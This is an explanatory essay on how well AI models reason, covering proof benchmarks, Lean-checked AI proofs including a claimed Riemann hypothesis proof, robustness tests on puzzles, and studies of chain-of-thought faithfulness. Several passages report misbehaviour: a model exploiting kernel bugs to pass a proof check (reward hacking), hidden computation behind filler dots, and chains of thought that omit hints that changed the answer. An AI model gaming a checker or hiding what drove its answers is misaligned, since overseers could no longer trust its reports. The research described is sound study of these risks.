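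FrontierMath and AIME check only the final answer, so a model can earn full marks with a flawed argument. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires complete proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 olympiad soon after the contest, before the problems could have entered the training data. Expert judges gave nearly all the models less than 5% of the marks, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 25%.

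Some of these models did well on AIME. The gap fits training that rewards only final answers.

Within months, newer models did far better on a harder contest. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems with written proofs and earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own, so Google's result is better supported. The Harvard Gazette's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz* (2025) reports that two Google DeepMind models earned a silver medal in 2024.

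Michael Brenner saw a similar change in his graduate course in applied mathematics at Harvard. In autumn 2023, AI solved 30 to 50% of the problems from the first three weeks. By spring 2025 it could solve the hardest ones, and he redesigned the course because he could no longer trust take-home exams. This is one teacher's experience, but the course covers nonlinear partial differential equations, which are very different from olympiad problems.

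### Open problems

An unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak into the training data. The data could still contain most of the ideas needed to solve it, but the model has to combine them, as human mathematicians usually do.

Early announcements of this kind tended to overstate the results. In October 2024, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, news spread that Meta had solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for a century. The task was to find functions that prove a changing system, such as a swinging pendulum, will remain stable. Meta's model found them for 10.1% of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier programs, and needed a lot of human help. In late 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with no human input. His claim was still awaiting peer review when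 The Decoder covered it in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

The claims grew much larger in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced a result on the unit-distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the greatest number of pairs among *n* points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart.

In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth can break down in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. In the forced version, an outside force acts on the fluid. Hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results, obtained with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their work built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI and Buckmaster's group both used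 Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean, while Buckmaster held one result back because its Lean check had not finished.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks later Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis.

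### What a Lean check establishes

Lean proofs are checked by a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from a few basic axioms. The kernel uses fixed rules, not the statistical guesswork of a language model, so it is well suited to checking long proofs that no person could read. But it can only confirm that the code proves the statement written in the code, and someone still has to check that this statement is the intended one.

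Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how the statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless programmer might write this using Lean's type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The code compiles, but the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person who knows Lean can spot this mistake in two lines of code. Other statements are much harder to check, such as a recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, which relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

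The same post shows why the phrase "checked in Lean" should be used carefully for OpenAI's 722 papers. Around 45% came with some Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. Authors have retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

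Another concern is that a model asked for a proof might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of doing the mathematics, which would be a form of reward hacking. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026 and that people began to worry about such exploits. He has not seen a model try one without being told to, but he wrote a checker called con-leche partly in response. The checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

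### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a finite value only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of s. The function is connected to the primes because the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

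Their position limits how irregular the primes can be. If the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) once x is at least a few thousand. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula puts the estimate within about 1.1 million of that. The bound would also hold for numbers so large that nobody could count the primes below them.

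Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note on his website. He said he had found it with Claude but did not name the version, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. He published 175,187 files of Lean code, containing about 17 million lines, instead of an ordinary paper. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but they rarely come in a form that a computer can check.

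A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of vetted mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their joint statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It covers four points:

1. **The formal statement is correct.** It was already part of Mathlib, where specialists had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof.
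2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel, con-leche and several checkers written by other people in different programming languages all accepted it.

At least two of the people who ran checks, Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result, because it had listed its shares on the stock market the day before the announcement. These ties are not a serious weakness, because the checkers are ordinary programs and don't depend on Claude's judgment. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work, and many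 others got the same result.

The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claimed the generalised one. The generalised hypothesis is the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are formed by multiplying the terms of the sum by a repeating pattern of numbers, such as 1, 0, −1, 0. Mathematicians use these functions to study how primes are spread among sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15.

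The machine checks also covered the generalised hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed it among five main theorems and found that all five depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have let the proof assume its own conclusion. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that a second kernel had checked all 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems without an error.

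The communities have not certified that the formal statement of the generalised version is right, because that statement comes from Alpöge's own files. The remaining doubt is small, since the statement is short, Mathlib already defined the L-functions, and Rubinstein has explained why the code expresses the intended statement. Alpöge does not claim to have proved the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers still more functions. According to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*, he wrote only that he expects the method to reach it with more time.

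### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude took the lead towards the end. He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about objects that behave like whole numbers but are easier to handle. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises Alpöge's account that he replaced this technique with successive transformations and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested that number should be the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Alpöge's timeline runs from October to 16 November.

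This division of credit depends on Alpöge's word, since Lean cannot check who had an idea. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His account of them comes from a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense".

Nobody yet understands the whole proof the way mathematicians usually understand one. Alpöge said a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he intends to write the argument up properly. Rubinstein, working with several AI models, has produced a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove them outright, and it relies partly on the Lean code. Others have begun to shorten the Lean proof.

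Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). He added that an argument that passed the computer's check would very probably convince him too, once he had worked through it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis. Under its rules, a proof must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and the institute considers a prize only after at least two years have passed since publication. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic but expected the road to real understanding to be long and difficult.

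A competing proof shows how much the Lean code sped up checking. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a paper in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to have proved the hypothesis without AI. Checking such a paper takes months. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*, several people using AI soon found possible problems in Masullo's argument, which he will have to resolve.

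### What the proofs leave open

The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. No earlier proof existed that could have leaked, and the checks make a shortcut unlikely. It is less clear how original the ideas are. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, found in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. Alpöge and Claude's proof, which nobody had yet digested, struck him at first glance as completely different, he told the Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

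A list of solved problems omits the failures, so it doesn't show how often a model succeeds. If OpenAI's model produced its 722 papers from 1,000 attempted problems, it succeeded about 72% of the time, which would be remarkable. If it attempted 100,000, it failed more than 99% of the time. In Live Science, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted something close to the second case, with AI sweeping through thousands of conjectures and solving a few famous ones. Reports of individual successes are also selective, because mathematicians who spend months with a model and get nowhere seldom announce it. This selection matters less for judging what is possible, since a single proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a model and an expert can reach that level, however many other attempts failed.

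The proof's validity also does not depend on how much computation went into finding it. But the cost of that computation determines how many people could do something similar, and checking the proof does not reveal that cost. Checking can itself require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

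The role of expert steering is harder to measure. Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and once told an interviewer that solving the Riemann hypothesis was his dream. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone. If they are right, the result is weak evidence of what Claude would do for someone who could not have picked the approach. A fair test would be to give the same model to people with less expertise and see how far they got. Still, the joint proof came much earlier than informed people expected. Some forecasters had thought the hypothesis would remain unproven until 2035, and a month before the announcement Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

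Lean may have been as important as the expert. If a model had written the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems with no feedback, making on average one mistake per million declarations, the whole would have been free of error about 23% of the time (0.999999^1,484,729). A model that writes in Lean does not need to be nearly so accurate, because the checker rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. The proof therefore shows what a model can achieve when a checker catches its mistakes. In work without one, a single mistake can go undetected and invalidate everything that depends on it.

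## Where the reasoning fails

In the Riemann proof, a checker could reject the model's mistakes. Robustness tests usually remove the checker and make a problem slightly different or longer. Someone who has learned long division can divide numbers they have never seen, including bigger ones. If a model's score falls sharply when the problems change in these ways, its earlier right answers probably came from something narrower than the general method.

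### Changed numbers and irrelevant facts

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, tested 25 models on variations of questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. The researchers turned 100 questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Every version of a question required the same steps to solve.

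They also made harder sets of problems. One added two clauses that required more work, such as a further discount. Another added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

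| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The drop in scores when questions use new names and numbers is the weakest of these findings. A score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points, so o1-preview's loss of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their statistical test but acknowledge that the drops are not significant under the one Ivanova and colleagues prefer.

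Chance cannot explain the effect of the irrelevant clause. For several models, the effect persisted even when the prompt contained eight worked solutions to versions of the same question, though some others improved a lot with this help. What the effect means is less clear. School problems seldom include an irrelevant number, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number it is given, and some pupils would make the same mistake.

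Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. That conclusion fits the small models better than o1-preview. Adding two clauses to the problems barely changed o1-preview's accuracy, and adding an irrelevant clause reduced it far less than it reduced the small models' accuracy. o1-preview was also the newest model in the study, released in September 2024.

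### Apple's puzzles

Several of the same researchers went on to test reasoning models. They had noticed that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one while models did worse, which suggested that the older problems had leaked into the training data. So Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

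- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Swap a row of n red checkers with a row of n blue ones by sliding and jumping forward. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Ferry actors and their agents across a river in a small boat without ever leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
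- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The main comparison used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without reasoning. The models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones.

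On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Their chains of thought grew longer with the size of the puzzle up to about that point and then became shorter, even though most of the token budget remained unused. When the prompt included the solution method, so that the models only had to carry out the steps, they still failed at about the same size.

The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

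### The replies

Lawsen (2025) replied to Apple's paper within the month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. The clearest objection was that Apple's test counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The revised Apple paper includes only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Its main finding on River Crossing still holds, because the models already failed with three pairs.

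Lawsen also argued that the longest answers would exceed the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks require some 41,000 tokens, which fits, and 13 disks require some 82,000, which doesn't. Apple's revision accordingly stops at 12. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which require only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop early by choice, since one had written that it would cut its answer short "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some of the unfinished answers, but it doesn't explain the illegal moves, the first of which came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

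Another objection is that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, although the simulator accepted either.

Finally, the comment reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could write a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen says this result rests on very few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is a textbook exercise the models have probably seen, and that a mathematics teacher who asks students to integrate by hand learns nothing from a student who uses software.

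Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. Apple's test measures whether a model can follow a long procedure in its own text, and in 2025 the models could not. Someone who only wants the puzzle solved can run the program, so it doesn't matter to them that the model is bad at listing moves.

### How small errors compound

A score can fall to zero without any sudden loss of ability, because errors compound over a long list of moves just as they do over the steps of a chain of thought. With independent, uncorrected errors and an accuracy of p per move, the chance of completing n moves is pⁿ. For Tower of Hanoi this gives:

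| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model in the first column appears competent at five disks and hopeless at ten, even though it is equally accurate on every move. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a chart of success against the number of disks shows a sharp drop.

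By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in accuracy per move can look like a sudden jump in ability on long puzzles. Going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single moves, but it raises the success rate at eight disks from 8% to 77%. The number of moves a model can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is its accuracy per move. That is 69 moves at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%, so each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model handle tasks about ten times longer.

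A constant error rate does not fully explain these failures, because the chance of an error on a given move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle. Suppose Claude's "near-perfect" result on 31 moves means 98%. At the same error rate per move, it should solve the 255-move puzzle about 85% of the time (0.98 to the power of 255/31), but it began to fail there. Shojaee and colleagues also report that it got past 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

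The researchers also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with the usual randomness, but none when it always chose the most likely token. So randomness was not the cause, though this doesn't rule out compounding errors, because the most likely token can itself be wrong.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) attributes the decline to self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. This would explain why more errors follow the first. It explains less well why the first error comes earlier in larger puzzles, unless failed attempts in the chain of thought already make errors more likely.

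### A few hard steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) looked at which moves models get wrong. They supplied the solution method for two of Apple's puzzles and asked for each move in a separate request, with no history to confuse the model. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move.

Voting can remove errors of this kind. Suppose the software keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead, each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree. The right answer then wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With an error rate of 8%, the vote goes wrong about once in 1,500 moves if the required lead is three, and about once in 2.3 million if it is six. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a similar scheme to complete a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million steps without an error.

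In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models got most moves right nearly every time but failed on a few of them more than half the time. On those few moves, more voting makes the result worse. If a single answer is right 40% of the time, a vote that requires a lead of three is right only 23% of the time, and one that requires a lead of six only 8%.

Most of the mistakes on these moves were copying errors. The model chose a legal, sensible move but then wrote out the board with one checker too many or too few in a long row of identical ones. Different models failed on different moves, so the puzzle itself is probably not the cause.

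Pushkin and Abbé got around most of the hard steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions and combining the predictions. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. But with 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with this method, compared with 460,000 when it predicted each move once.

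### Problems unlike the training data

If familiarity explains part of a model's success, the model should do worse the further a problem is from its training data. Researchers can test this properly only when they control that data, which in practice means using small models. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on artificial letter puzzles and found that their step-by-step reasoning broke down on puzzles that differed from the training set. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the small model Phi-3.5 extra training on 10,000 questions with one added clause. The model got slightly better at questions with one added clause but worse at questions with two.

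Training on larger problems can raise the size at which a model fails. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, not a language model, to fill in a variant of Sudoku in one go. After training on sizes 4 to 6, it solved 81% of puzzles at size 7 but only 3% at size 10. After training on sizes 6 to 8, it solved 72% at size 10. Someone who saw only the 72% score might think the network had learned a general method, when it had only been trained on larger puzzles.

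A similar doubt applies to the leading models, whose developers keep their training data secret. In Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University uses the term "inference horizon" for the limit of the steps a model has learned to follow. He thinks newer models have extended this horizon mostly by training on more examples, usually without learning the underlying algorithm.

A model can also get the right answer from the wrong rule. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute that found reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. Suppose every example in a puzzle keeps the tallest shape and deletes the others, and the tallest shape always happens to be blue. A model that keeps the blue shape will answer correctly until the tallest shape in a puzzle is red. Adding more puzzles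 to the test will expose the shortcut only if the two rules give different answers on some of them.

### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue". He also said it would be interesting to revisit the results, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of Apple's four puzzles on those models. For now, the claim rests on Bubeck's word, and he works for the company that sells the models.

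Some evidence from other tests supports him. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on a form of Blocks World and that their chains of thought grow in proportion to the length of the plan. That is the opposite of the shrinking effort Apple observed. In these chains, the models also work through the blocks in order, identifying what has to come off each stack first.

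Accuracy still falls on harder puzzles. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the puzzles at the easiest level, 69.5% and 58.1% at the next two, and 5.7% at the hardest, which was meant to be hard for people. The other three, all open models, solved between 0% and 1% at the hardest level. All four used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, but the extra tokens achieved almost nothing at the hardest level. GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.5, so these results don't contradict Bubeck.

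The most recent results come from Davis and colleagues, who compared their own small system with leading language models. The puzzles were very hard Sudokus, the Sudoku variant described above and mazes on a 30 × 30 grid in which only a shortest path counts as correct. In April 2026 they gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 200 puzzles of each kind. In October they gave newer models 50 of each.

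| Puzzle | All three models, April 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 0% | 54% | 68% |
| Sudoku variant | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest path in a maze | 0% | 26% | 26% |

The variant puzzles came from different sets in April and October, so that row doesn't measure progress. The other two rows are better evidence of a large gain in six months, although 50 puzzles are too few to show that GPT-6 Astra is better at Sudoku than Claude Opus 5.5. The October test also counted an answer as a failure if it passed 100,000 tokens or took more than an hour, so some failures may have been unfinished answers.

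These are still poor results for such simple rules. Davis and colleagues' own system has 800,000 parameters, far fewer than any leading language model, and it solved 99.999% of 422,786 hard Sudokus. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 28,000 tokens on each Sudoku, at a cost of $1.42, and still failed to solve a third of them.

Some of these failures have therefore lasted longer than others. In 2024, o1-preview could already handle extra clauses in school word problems. In late 2026, models still can't reliably carry out long, exact procedures, though they can manage much longer ones than before. The sharpest failures on problems unlike the training data come from small models, and every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that such results may not apply to the leading ones. For example, Davis and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to give Sudoku solutions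 with no written steps. It solved 99% of puzzles with one blank cell, 9% of those with 32 blanks and none of the real puzzles. This result provides little evidence about a model hundreds of times larger that can write out its working.

### What uneven ability implies

Language models can solve very hard problems yet fail at much easier ones, a pattern people in the field call jagged intelligence. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but found the shortest path through a maze only about a quarter of the time. Few people who can do the first would struggle with the second, given a pencil and enough time. Exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to go together, so a good result in one subject helps predict results in others, but this link is much weaker for language models.

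The claim that benchmark scores do not measure real ability is therefore too strong, but partly true. A valid proof is still valid if the model that wrote it fails at mazes, and models that solve unpublished mathematics problems can plainly solve problems of that kind. But their scores don't justify assuming that they can solve related problems that nobody has tested. A company that buys a model because of its mathematics score may find that the model miscopies a long list.

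Errors in long procedures are among the easiest to fix, because a model can write a program to do the work, or other software can check each step. For example, a standard search algorithm finds the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze in a fraction of a second. Errors caused by shortcuts or irrelevant details are harder to fix, because the answer looks normal and no program flags it. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

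The known failures therefore offer limited protection against danger. They would hinder a system that had to act alone through hundreds of steps with no feedback, but they would be much less of an obstacle to an attacker whose tools showed at once whether a step had worked. Jaggedness also makes reassuring test results less reliable, because a model that fails one dangerous task may still manage a similar one. Such results can also go out of date quickly, since the Sudoku scores went from zero to more than half between April and October.

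## Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

Nobody can test a model on every dangerous task, so developers also read its chain of thought, the text it writes while it works. This text may help the model get the answer right, it may contain the steps that produced the answer, and a reader may be able to learn from it what produced the answer. One of these can be true without the others, and how much developers learn depends on which are true. For example, when a student copies a neighbour's answer and then writes out convincing working, the working did not produce the answer and does not show where it came from.

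The higher scores from prompting and reinforcement learning leave little doubt that writing a chain of thought helps. It is much harder to establish faithfulness, the degree to which the chain matches the process that produced the answer.

### Dots in place of words

Researchers can test whether the words matter by removing them and keeping the extra tokens. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small language model on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of numbers, the model must determine whether any three add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

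On lists of 12, the model was right 66% of the time when it had to answer at once, which was close to guessing, and 100% of the time with a row of dots before the answer. On a second puzzle, about pairs, it scored 95.1% with worked steps, 93.6% with dots and 78.7% with neither.

The dots help because the network calculates something at every token, and later tokens can use the results. The network can add one pair of numbers at one dot and another pair at the next, then check whether a third number completes any of these sums, while a reader sees only the dots.

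The dots let the model do more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence, so they don't help with a long series of steps that depend on each other. The model also needed special training, in which half the examples showed worked steps that split into independent parts. When trained on dots alone, it did no better than with no dots.

Google's PaLM gained nothing from printing dots in 2022, but some newer models do gain a little. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that, on a task called two-fact addition, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and a row of counting numbers raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Both are large general-purpose models, so this kind of hidden calculation no longer requires a model built for the experiment.

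### Training on the wrong steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from solutions alone. Others also learned from written steps that recorded how a standard search algorithm had explored each maze. For a third set of models, the researchers shuffled these records so that each maze came with the record from a different maze.

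| Training data | Mazes like those in training | Cave-like mazes, unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Solutions and correct steps | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Solutions and steps from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

Irrelevant steps helped as much as correct ones, so the model's accuracy did not depend on the steps making sense. The irrelevant steps may have worked like the dots, by adding computation. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency is what matters, because shuffling a small share of the records gave worse results than shuffling none or all of them.

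The models that learned from correct steps didn't always write correct steps. On mazes harder than those in training, only 52% of the right answers followed a valid search record. In one model trained on cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, raised accuracy from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of right answers with valid steps from 81% to 43%. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

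These models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, though the group reports largely similar results from a pretrained model with 8 billion. The experiment shows that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but it doesn't show that the same is true of the text leading models write.

### Steps that make little difference

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined individual steps in chains written by larger models. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a step can look unnecessary when an earlier one has the same content. A step's score is the average of the two changes in confidence. If confidence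 falls from 90% to 86% in one case and from 50% to 40% in the other, the step scores (0.04 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.07.

On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did more than 30% of those from Kimi K2.6, a much larger model. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work. In one example, the model wrote a correct check, but when the researchers altered the numbers before it, the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. This is a reason to doubt that written "aha moments" show how a model reached its answer.

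The score probably misses some useful steps. The model has to answer immediately after the altered step, so a step that matters only through later ones can seem to have no effect. A second test partly addresses this problem. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy mostly unchanged, while deleting the highest-scoring ones quickly reduced it. So the chains contained a lot of padding, but some of the steps did produce the answer.

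### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

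Young ran a similar test on 12 open models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on the method of classification, since three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. They also depend on the hints. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used different hints and found that R1 described their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning models may therefore be more faithful, though they are still far from reliable.

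By a simple keyword count, the models Young tested acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers, so someone who sees only the answer misses much of the evidence. Most people can't see the leading models' raw chains of thought, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish them. For its unit-distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, as Quanta Magazine points out.

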